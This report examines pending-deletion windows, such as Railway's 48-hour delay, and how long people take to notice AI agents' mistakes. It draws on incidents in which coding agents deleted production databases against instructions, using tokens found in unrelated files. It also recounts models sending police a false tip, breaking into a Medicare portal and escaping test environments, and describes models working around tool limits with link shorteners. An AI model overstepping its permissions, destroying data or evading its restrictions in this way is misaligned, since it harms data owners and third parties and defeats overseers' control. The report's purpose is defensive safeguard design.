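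Replit had no deletion window to delay the agent's command, but the rollback made the data recoverable, as a soft delete would have. A window would also have helped, provided that Lemkin learned about it from a source other than the agent. If he had believed the agent, he might have let the window expire without recovering the data. A service should therefore notify a person directly instead of relying on the agent to do so.

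Another agent, Claude Code, deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, writes that the agent was trying to remove duplicate resources it had created by mistake. It was using Terraform, a tool that creates and destroys cloud resources from a written description. DataTalks.Club's founder, Alexey Grigorev, published the details in March 2026.

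Grigorev had no window to cancel the deletion himself. AWS restored the database within 24 hours, after he paid for a higher level of support. He evidently noticed while a copy still existed, so a window with a cancel button would probably have saved him the wait and the fee. He later added more backups, daily restore tests, and deletion protection, a setting that blocks deletion of a resource until someone turns the setting off.

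### Railway's 48 hours

Railway introduced a deletion window for whole projects in March 2025, more than a year before the PocketOS incident. It did so after frequent messages from customers who had deleted the wrong project (Railway, *Changelog #0230*, 2025). A customer who deleted a project on the dashboard could undo the deletion within 48 hours or choose "force delete" to skip the wait.

Railway then extended the window to volumes, the units of storage that hold databases. Abdelwahab describes the process in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*. When someone deletes a volume on the dashboard, the software records a deletion date 48 hours away and emails the administrators. It then waits until someone cancels the deletion or the 48 hours end. If an error interrupts the process, the software clears the deletion date and keeps the volume.

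The code that starts this process, however, deletes the volume immediately unless the request specifies a delay and identifies both the user and the "patch", a numbered set of changes that the dashboard creates. If a part of Railway's software omitted the delay by mistake, or had no patch number to provide, it would skip the window without anybody intending it. Rejecting or delaying incomplete requests would have prevented this.

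The window didn't cover `volumeDelete`, the Railway API command for deleting a volume. The customer in the first section, antjanlaban, lost production data this way at about 20:40 UTC on 13 April 2026, while trying to fix a database that wouldn't start because it had two volumes in the same place.

Railway's API documentation already warned that the command was permanent. Railway changed the command only after it destroyed another company's database eleven days later and the story spread widely.

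### PocketOS, 24 April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. Its founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account of the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On the afternoon of Friday 24 April, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. Cursor ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a volume.

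The agent needed a token, a long password that lets a program use an account. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed the holder to delete anything in the account. The agent sent one `volumeDelete` request, and nine seconds later the production database was gone, apparently along with its backups.

When Crane asked why, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A language model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its output, but this one fits what happened. The agent had also violated instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them.

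Crane complained that Railway's tokens all had full powers. Abdelwahab replied for Railway that customers could limit a token to one workspace or project, but conceded that the website didn't make this choice obvious. A token limited to the staging environment would have prevented the deletion even without a pending-deletion window.

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. PocketOS meanwhile restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars at rental companies that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day rebuilding the records from payments, calendars and emails.

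### How Railway recovered the data

Crane announced in a post dated 27 April, two to three days after the deletion, that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that the recovery was apparently complete.

The restoration itself seems to have been quick. According to SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds*, which summarises a report in The Register, Cooper's team restored the data within an hour, presumably counted from when the team started, since it can't be an hour from the deletion. A Railway spokesperson told Chandler that much of the delay arose because a support engineer thought somebody else was already handling the request.

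Abdelwahab explains that the `volumeDelete` command had also removed the database records listing the backups, so they looked unavailable to the customer. Railway also keeps disaster backups in another location, whether or not customers have set up their own. Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy the team used.

Other Railway customers couldn't rely on those copies. Antjanlaban asked for any backup from before the deletion, and the employee who replied called the deletion permanent without mentioning the disaster backups. Crane had the chief executive's attention and a story that had spread widely online. It isn't clear whether that made the difference, but a small company planning for its own mistakes should assume it would be told the deletion is permanent.

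### What the two routes can show

The PocketOS deletion looks like a natural test of the window, because a person deleting the same volume on the dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it. Crane knew about the mistake within ten minutes. If he had received the usual restoration link and it had worked, he could have stopped the deletion with nearly two days to spare. The missing wait was therefore a major cause of the loss. The antjanlaban case suggests that such losses aren't limited to agents, since the customer reported choosing the wrong volume personally.

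But two cases aren't enough to estimate how often the window works. That would require knowing how many mistaken deletions customers made by each route and how many they reversed. Dashboard users also differ from people who send API requests. They can see the volume on the screen, for example, and may make fewer mistakes.

The delay might also have hidden the mistake. Crane probably noticed so quickly because the database had disappeared. In the simplified code that Abdelwahab published, Railway detaches running programs from a volume only at the final deletion. If the real system works that way, and nothing else disconnects the database sooner, PocketOS's database would have kept working until Sunday afternoon. The email to administrators would then have been the only warning, whereas Atlassian's planned suspension would cut off access at the start.

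If Crane had needed Railway's help to cancel the deletion, a 48-hour window might not have been enough. The support team had no answer after 30 hours, and news of the recovery came at about the time the window would have closed, or later.

The comparison also cannot show what the agent would have done next. It was trying to solve a login problem, and a delayed deletion would not have solved it. The agent might have moved on to something else or looked for another way to remove the volume.

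### What Railway changed and what it left open

Within days of the incident, Railway made `volumeDelete` wait 48 hours and also delayed the deletion of backups. Abdelwahab wrote that "all deletes now soft delete for 48 hours". In its changelog of 1 May, however, Railway promised the delay only for volumes.

On 18 June 2026, about seven weeks later, a customer was using Railway's command-line tool to delete empty duplicate projects when the tool also deleted a live one. The customer asked for help the same day in *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres* (whoszsubham, 2026), because the project held data for shops that were using the customer's app. Railway replied that the deletion had taken effect immediately and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made through the dashboard. It said its storage team would check whether the disk still existed, but that recovery was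 unlikely at that stage.

The reply was too broad, since volumes deleted through the API did have a window by then, but it was apparently right about projects. In sungkhum's forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, from shortly after the PocketOS incident, Railway staff explained that they had changed the API command that PocketOS's agent had used. A different command, which deleted a whole project including its volumes, still had no delay.

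Railway (2026) had announced that project command, `railway delete`, in January. In the same announcement, it introduced instructions that teach coding agents how to use Railway, and listed the command among improvements to the tool those agents would use. Railway's reference page for the command warns that the deletion is permanent and lists an option, `--yes`, that skips the confirmation. An agent can't easily answer an interactive prompt, so it has a strong reason to use that option.

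Earlier in the year, another customer, vitalife360dental, had lost a production project through Railway's command-line interface (CLI). In *ACCIDENTAL CLI DELETION*, the customer already knew that the tool skipped the dashboard's trash, and hoped in vain that Railway had its own backup. After the PocketOS incident, Railway's spokesperson nevertheless told Chandler that the delay existed in the "Dashboard, CLI, etc".

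Customers found other gaps. In *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026), Railway explained that a deleted volume had a 48-hour window but a wiped one did not. In *Accidental deletion of workspace/project* (simtransforma), Railway refused to restore a workspace, which can contain many projects, because deleting a workspace is irreversible. The table lists the deletion routes these accounts describe.

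| Action on Railway | Wait before the data is gone |
|---|---|
| Delete a project on the dashboard | 48 hours since March 2025, with a "force delete" option at launch |
| Delete a volume on the dashboard | 48 hours |
| Delete a volume through the API | None until late April 2026, then 48 hours |
| Delete a project with the command-line tool | None, as of June 2026 |
| Wipe a volume | None, as of May 2026 |
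| Delete a workspace | None |

Railway had added its delays one command at a time, usually after somebody lost data. A delay in the storage system would cover every command, because they all end by destroying the same disk space. According to Abdelwahab, the last step is a single instruction to the machine that holds the volume. If that machine waited 48 hours before reusing the space, staff could recover a volume however the customer had deleted it. Other services have options for skipping the wait, but these are documented, so customers can find and block them.

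### Volumes that seem to survive deletion

The new delay caused a different problem in August 2026. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted* (meirelon), a customer wrote that Railway's command-line tool reported a volume as deleted and the API returned `true`, but the volume stayed in the list. The customer tried five ways to remove it, including attaching it to a new service and then deleting the service. Railway replied that the deletion had worked and the volume was in its 48-hour window.

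alfer-svg (2026), in *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, describes the same thing. This customer tried six approaches and then asked Railway to remove the volume from its end. The volume was already due to disappear on 18 August, and Railway added that nobody could shorten the wait.

Both reports seem to come from the delay Railway introduced after the PocketOS incident. An older discussion that alfer-svg mentions probably has a different cause. In *Phantom volume visible in CLI but not in dashboard* (mre-scrum-master), the delete command failed with an error message, whereas in August it reported success.

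An agent could easily make the same mistake as these customers. Developers often tell agents to check their work, so an agent that deletes a volume may list the volumes to confirm that it is gone. If the volume is still there, repeating the command is a reasonable next step. In Abdelwahab's published code, a repeated request joins the deletion already in progress, so it neither restarts nor shortens the 48-hour delay.

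Trying other commands is more dangerous, because some of them have no pending-deletion window. An agent that can't delete a volume might delete the project that contains it, which would immediately delete everything else in the project. It might also pick the wrong volume. Alfer-svg's unwanted volume was called `postgres-volume-R-MM`, and the live one in the same project was called `postgres-volume`. The customer asked Railway not to touch the live one, but an agent might not be as careful.

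In the summer of 2026, chloedaly (2026, *Volume ID*) asked Railway to clear a "stuck" volume that was pending deletion and seemed to be blocking a new one. Railway found that the old volume was already gone and that the one in its place was newer, in use and holding about 2.6 GB of data. An agent told to clear whatever was in the way would have deleted live data.

The window worked correctly in these cases, and a better message would fix most of the confusion. Meirelon suggested replacing "deleted" with "queued for deletion — retained for 48h". Adding the exact deletion time and saying that no further action is needed would help an agent as much as a person. Meirelon also pointed out that the dashboard doesn't show volumes with no service attached, so a customer has to find the email to cancel the deletion of one.

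### Rescues within a window

Confirmed rescues are hard to find. The best candidate on Railway's forum dates from a few days after the API change. A customer deleted the wrong database volume at 19:47 UTC on 5 May and asked for help within minutes (shawn-gay, 2026, *Postgres DB Recovery*). An automated reply pointed to the restoration link in the customer's email, and the customer marked the problem as solved. The link presumably worked, but the customer didn't say so.

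*Help! prod project accidentally deleted* (aqlong) describes how a clean-up program in another customer's staging environment deleted the production project because it wasn't in staging's list of active projects. Somebody restored the project that morning, but the same program deleted it again at about 10:20. Cancelling a deletion doesn't remove its cause, so the person who cancels also has to stop the program or agent that requested it. Revoking its token is probably the quickest way.

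In the forum post *Deleted app in Studio*, a user of Google's AI Studio deleted an app after misleading instructions from Google's Gemini model. The user noticed the same day. According to the reply, the data was well within a 30-day recovery period, but the outcome isn't known.

Other customers had a window and still lost their data. One of them, siddheshbmane, noticed the mistake in time but couldn't cancel the deletion. In *Want to restore the deleted database* (March 2026), the customer asked Railway for help while two deleted volumes were still recoverable. A Railway employee pointed to the restoration buttons in the notification emails and said support staff couldn't restore the volumes. The customer had already looked and found no way to restore them, and the 48 hours ran out while the two were exchanging messages.

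The window can also be too short. *Need to restore a deleted project with production data* (2026) is about a project that a customer deleted on the dashboard between 7 and 10 May. By the time the customer asked for it back, the 48-hour window had passed and Railway couldn't recover it.

A month earlier, an agent deleted an entire Railway project belonging to thwu1, who found out within half an hour (*My claude code deleted the whole project, is it possible to recover*, 2026). Other users suggested looking for a restoration email or a tab of deleted projects, but thwu1 could find neither. The agent had probably used a command that skipped the pending-deletion window, although nobody in the discussion confirmed this.

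### Why losses are easier to find

A successful rescue usually leaves no public record. Someone who recovers a database by clicking a link in an email has no reason to post about it on a forum, and a company that nearly lost its customers' data has good reasons to keep quiet. Railway introduced its window partly so that customers would no longer have to ask for help. If the window works, most forum posts about deleted data will come from customers who couldn't use it to recover theirs.

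The effect on the public record can be large. Suppose that customers make 100 mistaken deletions and reverse 90 of them. If 2% of the rescues and half of the losses end up on the forum, it will contain about

> 90 × 0.02 = 1.8 rescues and 10 × 0.5 = 5 losses

A reader would conclude that the window lets people undo about a quarter of mistaken deletions, when it lets them undo nine in ten. The reporting rates here are invented, but any large difference between them will bias the estimate in the same direction.

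Early reports also tend to stay in circulation after they have been corrected. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, records "significant data loss". Its AI-generated summary has the same date as Crane's announcement that the data was back. A week later, Chandler's article still said PocketOS had recovered from the three-month-old backup, although further down it quoted Railway's statement that Railway had restored the data. The separate AI Incident Database does mention the recovery.

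Some reported losses never happened. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, danniel-porto (May 2026) accused Railway's own agent of erasing a database. The agent had proposed deleting the volume and creating a new one, but Railway holds such changes until a user approves them. The screenshots showed that the changes had been discarded, so the data should still have been there. The approval rule had prevented the loss, but a count based on forum titles would include it as one caused by an agent.

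Some losses are also missing from the record. A company may quietly restore an old backup rather than admit that its agent deleted a database, and some deletions go unnoticed for a long time. A list of disasters therefore can't show whether pending-deletion windows work well, and the bias in the record doesn't prove that they do.

Railway could publish something much better than a list, because its software records every delayed deletion and whether somebody cancelled it. The company could report how many deletions customers cancel, how soon, and whether a person or an API token requested them. Some cancellations would only be changes of mind, and the figures would miss mistaken deletions that nobody recognised as mistakes. But they would show whether customers use the 48-hour window to cancel deletions, and how many cancel in the last few hours, which would be too late if the window were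 slightly shorter.

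## How quickly people notice an AI agent's mistake, 2026

A delay window is long enough only if someone notices the mistake before it closes. In 2026 the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed several incidents with enough dates to work out how long that took. None of the incidents had a delay window or warning notice, so the dates show how long a mistake can last when nobody is notified.

### A false tip to the police

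At 11:27 p.m. on Saturday 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model's job was to invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One page had a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, but the website gave no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

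Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude submitted it, and told the police on 7 October, after 81 days. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police, who had not known about the tip, then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and that it had never reached an investigator. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

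The police had little chance of noticing the mistake, because a false tip looks much like a vague but honest one. Only Anthropic had the record of what the model had done. If Anthropic's software had held the form for 48 hours, the window would have closed late on Monday, after a full working day. That would have been plenty of time to cancel, but only if someone was reading notices from an automated test.

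The model's instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, personal details and anything destructive, but still allowed it to submit forms. Blocking form submissions would have been simpler and would have stopped this tip without monitoring. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes three other kinds of incident. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a webpage-fetching tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. But these cases are more worrying for deletion windows than the tip is, because an agent that works around a limit on its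 tools might also work around a waiting period.

### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It got in without a password by making the server run its instructions through a public reporting page. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026).

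Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI noticed the access in mid-August, while reviewing its models' earlier activity because of an incident at another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September, using a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Somebody read the email the next day. The agency informed Australia's cyber security authorities on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

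Taking mid-August as the 15th, the stages were:

> 58 days for OpenAI to notice + 26 to tell the agency + 12 for the agency to ask for details = 96 days

The 26-day wait was largely OpenAI's choice, because it wanted to finish investigating before sending a detailed account. It later conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Waiting for a full account would be a bad policy for a pending deletion, because whoever can cancel it needs the warning early, even if the warning contains little more than the name of the database.

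The last 12 days show that a notice may not get a prompt response. If a 7-day window had opened when OpenAI sent the email, it would have closed on 17 September, five days before the agency asked its first question. A clear deadline might have produced a faster reply, but a five-paragraph email in a public inbox is easy to treat as routine.

### Minutes or months

Anthropic took longer still to find a break-in from January 2026. Its models had gained access to other organisations' systems during security tests that were supposed to run without an internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models did, found three such incidents. It missed the fourth, the January break-in, because it overlooked some transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff found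 those transcripts in August while collecting material for an outside reviewer.

| Mistake | Time until the developer noticed | Time until those affected heard |
|---|---|---|
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 72 days | 81 days |
| Break-in at the Medicare portal | About 58 days | 84 days |
| Break-in during a security test, January 2026 | At least 6 months | At least 6 months |

Windows of 48 hours, 7 days and 30 days would all have closed before the developer noticed any of these. Azure's default 90-day window for deleted keys would still have been open at the first two notifications, with nine and six days left, but would have closed before Services Australia asked its first question on day 96.

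People tend to notice mistaken deletions much faster. Crane knew about the PocketOS deletion within ten minutes, and an Atlassian customer complained eight minutes after the script started. For cases like these, 48 hours is ample, and 30 days adds little except extra time when people are away for weekends and holidays.

How quickly people notice an agent's mistake probably depends on whether they lose something they use. Deleting a database takes down the website that relies on it, but a false tip or a copied file leaves everything working, so someone has to look for the mistake to find it.

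None of these cases took between two days and a month to notice, the range where choosing a longer window would matter most. There are too few cases to conclude that such delays are rare. The Railway customer who asked for a project back after the 48 hours had passed shows that some mistakes do fall in that range.

### Moonwell's four minutes

In February 2026, a month before an attacker tried to take control of it, the lending project Moonwell mispriced a token its customers used as collateral, at about $1.12 instead of roughly $2,200. The error was in a change that, according to Rekt, had gone through governance. Someone noticed four minutes after the change took effect.

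The price was apparently wrong because the code treated the token's value in ether as dollars. Dividing $2,200 by 1.12 gives about $1,960, which was close to the price of one ether at the time. Anyone who saw the resulting price would have known at once that it was wrong, but a reviewer reading the code would have had to notice that it never multiplied by the price of ether.

Lending projects protect themselves by letting outsiders repay a loan that its collateral no longer covers and take collateral in return. When a token worth $2,200 was priced at $1.12, sound loans looked unsafe, and an outsider could collect a token by repaying about a dollar of debt. Moonwell ended up with $1.78 million of bad debt, meaning loans that their remaining collateral could not cover.

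Noticing the error took four minutes, but correcting the price required a five-day process. Compound had the same problem in 2021, when a repair had to wait as long as any other change.

The faulty change reportedly involved an AI model, but the model may not have written the faulty line. People also had the chance to check the code before it ran, and nobody stopped it. If the change went through the same process as its correction, they had about five days to review it.

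### When a wait postpones the discovery

At Moonwell the wait came before the effect, and people recognised the error by its effect. Suppose that people notice a mistake *d* days after it takes effect, and that the window lasts *W* days. Measured from the request, they notice after *W* + *d* days. To cancel in time, they would need

> *W* + *d* + time to cancel < *W*

which is impossible for any window. A longer wait delays the discovery by exactly as much as it delays the deadline. A month's wait at Moonwell would probably have meant discovering the wrong price a month and four minutes after approval.

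The wait becomes useful if some of a change's effects appear before the delay ends. A cloud service makes this happen by disabling a key at the start of the deletion window. During its five-day delay, Moonwell could have calculated the new price without using it for loans, and alerted someone if it differed from the old price by more than, say, 5%. The actual difference was 99.95%. Cai and colleagues' program, which runs DAO proposals on a private copy of the blockchain, could also show a proposal's effects early.

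A trial run reveals an error only if someone compares the result with something independent of the change. If Moonwell had tested the new code against another version with the same missing conversion, both would have given $1.12. Deciding what to compare also takes work for each kind of change, while a plain wait takes one line in a settings file, which may be why plain waits are so common.

### Two hundred deletions a day

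Where early effects aren't available, people have to inspect the pending steps themselves. Suppose a company runs 50 agents and each requests four deletions a day:

> 50 × 4 = 200 new pending items a day
>
> 200 × 3 minutes = 600 minutes, or 10 hours of review a day

Three minutes is barely enough time to look up what a database contains and who last used it. The airline pilots in Olson and Sarter's study missed conflicts even though they had far fewer decisions to make.

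A longer window makes the queue longer but doesn't change the daily workload. If nobody can clear an item before its window ends, a 48-hour window leaves 400 items pending at any time, a 7-day window leaves 1,400, and a 30-day window leaves 6,000.

A longer window can also hide understaffing. One reviewer who works eight hours every day gets through 160 items, so the backlog grows by 40 a day. If the reviewer takes the oldest first, a new item waits a quarter of a day longer for each day of backlog:

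> waiting time after *t* days = 40*t* / 160 = *t* / 4 days

The wait for review reaches 48 hours on day 8, 7 days on day 28 and 30 days on day 120. Once the wait reaches the length of the company's chosen window, about one deletion in five goes ahead without review, regardless of which window it chose. With the 30-day window, the review process would appear to managers to work for the first four months.

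Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for more break-ins, which gives an idea of the review workload at a large developer. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed more closely. A person spending three minutes on each of these would have needed 460,000 hours, or about 230 years of full-time work. The search found no further incidents of similar severity.

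Shi and DiFranzo argue that when users stop watching each step, the checking moves elsewhere, often to a point when it is too late to intervene. Their audit of published documents includes no user data, so it doesn't measure how often people check an agent's work. The number of deletions alone makes it unlikely that a company with 50 busy agents inspects each one carefully.

### Sorting actions by how hard they are to undo

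One way to reduce the load is to delay only the steps that people can't easily reverse. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 agent tools into five classes, which they call R0 to R4. The tools came from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to outside services.

| Class | What it means | Tools | Suggested rule for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing outside | 333 | Act freely |
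| R1 | The earlier state can come back exactly | 31 | Act, then notify |
| R2 | A further step gives an acceptable result at a known cost | 18 | Ask, or use an agreed budget |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 | Ask each time |
| R4 | Irreversible | 115 | Never act alone |

A deletion window can move an action to a lower class. Under these definitions, permanently deleting a database is R4. If an administrator can restore the database from an emailed link for 48 hours, the deletion is closer to R3 until the link expires, because the agent can't undo it alone.

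The classes depend heavily on who assigns them. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI model had proposed, and rated 148. Of those ratings, 75 matched the original class and 67 were higher, meaning harder to undo. Much of the disagreement came from different assumptions, such as whether an outsider might see the change or who would carry out the recovery.

Whether an action is reversible can also depend on the machine. When Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened a browser tab containing unsaved text in a plain form, the text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three. A rule that treats closing a tab as reversible would therefore be correct only for some users.

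Waghmare and Sufi also used recordings of earlier agent runs to see which steps various rules would have stopped. In 29 of the runs, an attack on the agent had succeeded and they could identify the harmful action. A rule requiring the agent to ask first only for the most severe actions would have stopped 9 of the 29. Requiring it to ask before any action that changed data would have stopped 18.

Their own rule stopped all 29. Once an agent has read any data, the rule treats every later step that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. All 11 additional catches depended on treating a webpage visit as a possible leak, since the page request can carry private data to the site's owner.

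The severe-only rule would have made 1,087 requests for approval in the 1,209 harmless runs, 43% fewer than the 1,904 under Waghmare and Sufi's rule, but it would have missed 20 of the 29 attacks. Because the runs were recordings, the figures don't show what the agents would have done after a refusal, or whether a tired reviewer would have approved the attacks anyway.

### Messages, disclosures and break-ins

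Waghmare and Sufi classify any intended disclosure to outsiders as R4, so a delay on a message is useful only before the message is sent.

Delaying a message for long often defeats the message's purpose. A customer who asks whether a flight is still running needs an answer before the flight leaves. The same applies to payments with a deadline and bookings for the last seat. A one-minute delay might be acceptable in these cases, but few people could review a message properly in that time.

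Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) covers security tests in which Anthropic's models reached real systems. A software package from one of these tests was online for only about an hour but ran on 15 real systems. Taking it down prevented further copies but did not undo the runs that had already happened.

A break-in is even harder to stop with a delay, because the agent never submits a request that the service could hold. The Medicare portal processed the model's instructions as ordinary use of a public page. Even if Services Australia had required a 30-day wait before anyone could delete a file, the model could still have read it immediately. A delay on the agent's side would have had to apply to every web request, which would have left the agent hardly able to do any work.

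Shi and DiFranzo make the related point that safeguards can differ between tools. An agent may have to stop before deleting a file but be free to send a message. If a company adds a pending-deletion window and then considers its agents supervised, it has overlooked many actions it can't undo.

### AI supervisors before irreversible steps

Another AI model can check a pending step much faster than a person, which makes a short wait more useful. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested five models in this role in a simulated office for an online shop. A "worker" agent handled tasks such as compensating customers for late deliveries. The tasks contained traps, including an outdated policy and customers with the same name.

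Before every refund, cancellation, email, stock adjustment or declaration that the task was finished, the supervisor saw the work so far and the step about to be taken. It could let the step proceed or, once per run, replace it with a different action. Nobody told it whether the run was going to fail. Of the 87 runs, 62 were going to fail and 25 were going to succeed.

To measure the effect of an intervention, Canale and Soulis restored the simulation to the moment before the step, applied the supervisor's replacement and let the worker continue. They did this five times, and another five times with the worker's original action. The second set mattered because an agent sometimes recovers on a second try without help. The score was

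> success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action − 5 points for intervening

averaged over all the runs.

| Supervisor | Intervened in failing runs | Improvement in failing runs | False alarms | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 points | 3 of 25 | 27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 points | 1 of 25 | 21.7 |
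| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 points | 8 of 25 | 19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 points | 3 of 25 | 18.1 |

All five supervisors intervened in nearly every failing run, but even the best raised the success rate by less than half, partly because repairing a task is harder than stopping one. A veto only has to stop a deletion, so the high intervention rates are encouraging. But they don't prove that the supervisors would veto the right step, because an intervention anywhere in a failing run counted, including one well before the worker went wrong.

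GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it reviewed a complete run that it knew had failed, but by only 30.6 points when it had to act during the run. During runs, it tended to intervene early and make the worker read another document, but the worker could still make the same mistake afterwards. A company that chose a supervisor by how well it explained past accidents could therefore end up with one that was poor at preventing them during a run.

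All the failing runs in the test came from three weaker worker models, while 18 of the 25 successful runs came from a stronger one, so a supervisor might have intervened whenever it recognised the weaker models' style, without spotting a mistake. To check for this, Canale and Soulis added more successful runs from the weaker models. The supervisors raised false alarms on 8% of the weaker models' successes and 18% of the stronger model's, whereas relying on style would have produced more false alarms on the weaker models.

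The failures were also unusually consistent, because Canale and Soulis kept only tasks that a worker failed at least twice in three attempts and rarely completed from the restored point. An agent that deletes the wrong volume because of one unlucky guess might be easier or harder to catch. None of the workers were trying to deceive the supervisor.

At the false-alarm rates in the table, a person at the company with 200 deletions a day would have to check between 8 and 64 correct deletions, which would take between 24 minutes and a little over three hours. The real number might be lower, because each test run gave the supervisor about 17 chances to raise a false alarm. Checking all 200 would take ten hours.

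The saving depends on the supervisor having the right information. In the simulation, the shop's documents always contained the correct policy. A real company's records may be wrong, and a supervisor that relies on the same records as the agent is likely to repeat its mistake.

Anthropic adopted a narrower version of the idea after the break-ins. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that automatically detects attempts to escape a test environment or unexpected access to the internet. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The person can take as long as they need, because the action stays blocked if they do nothing.
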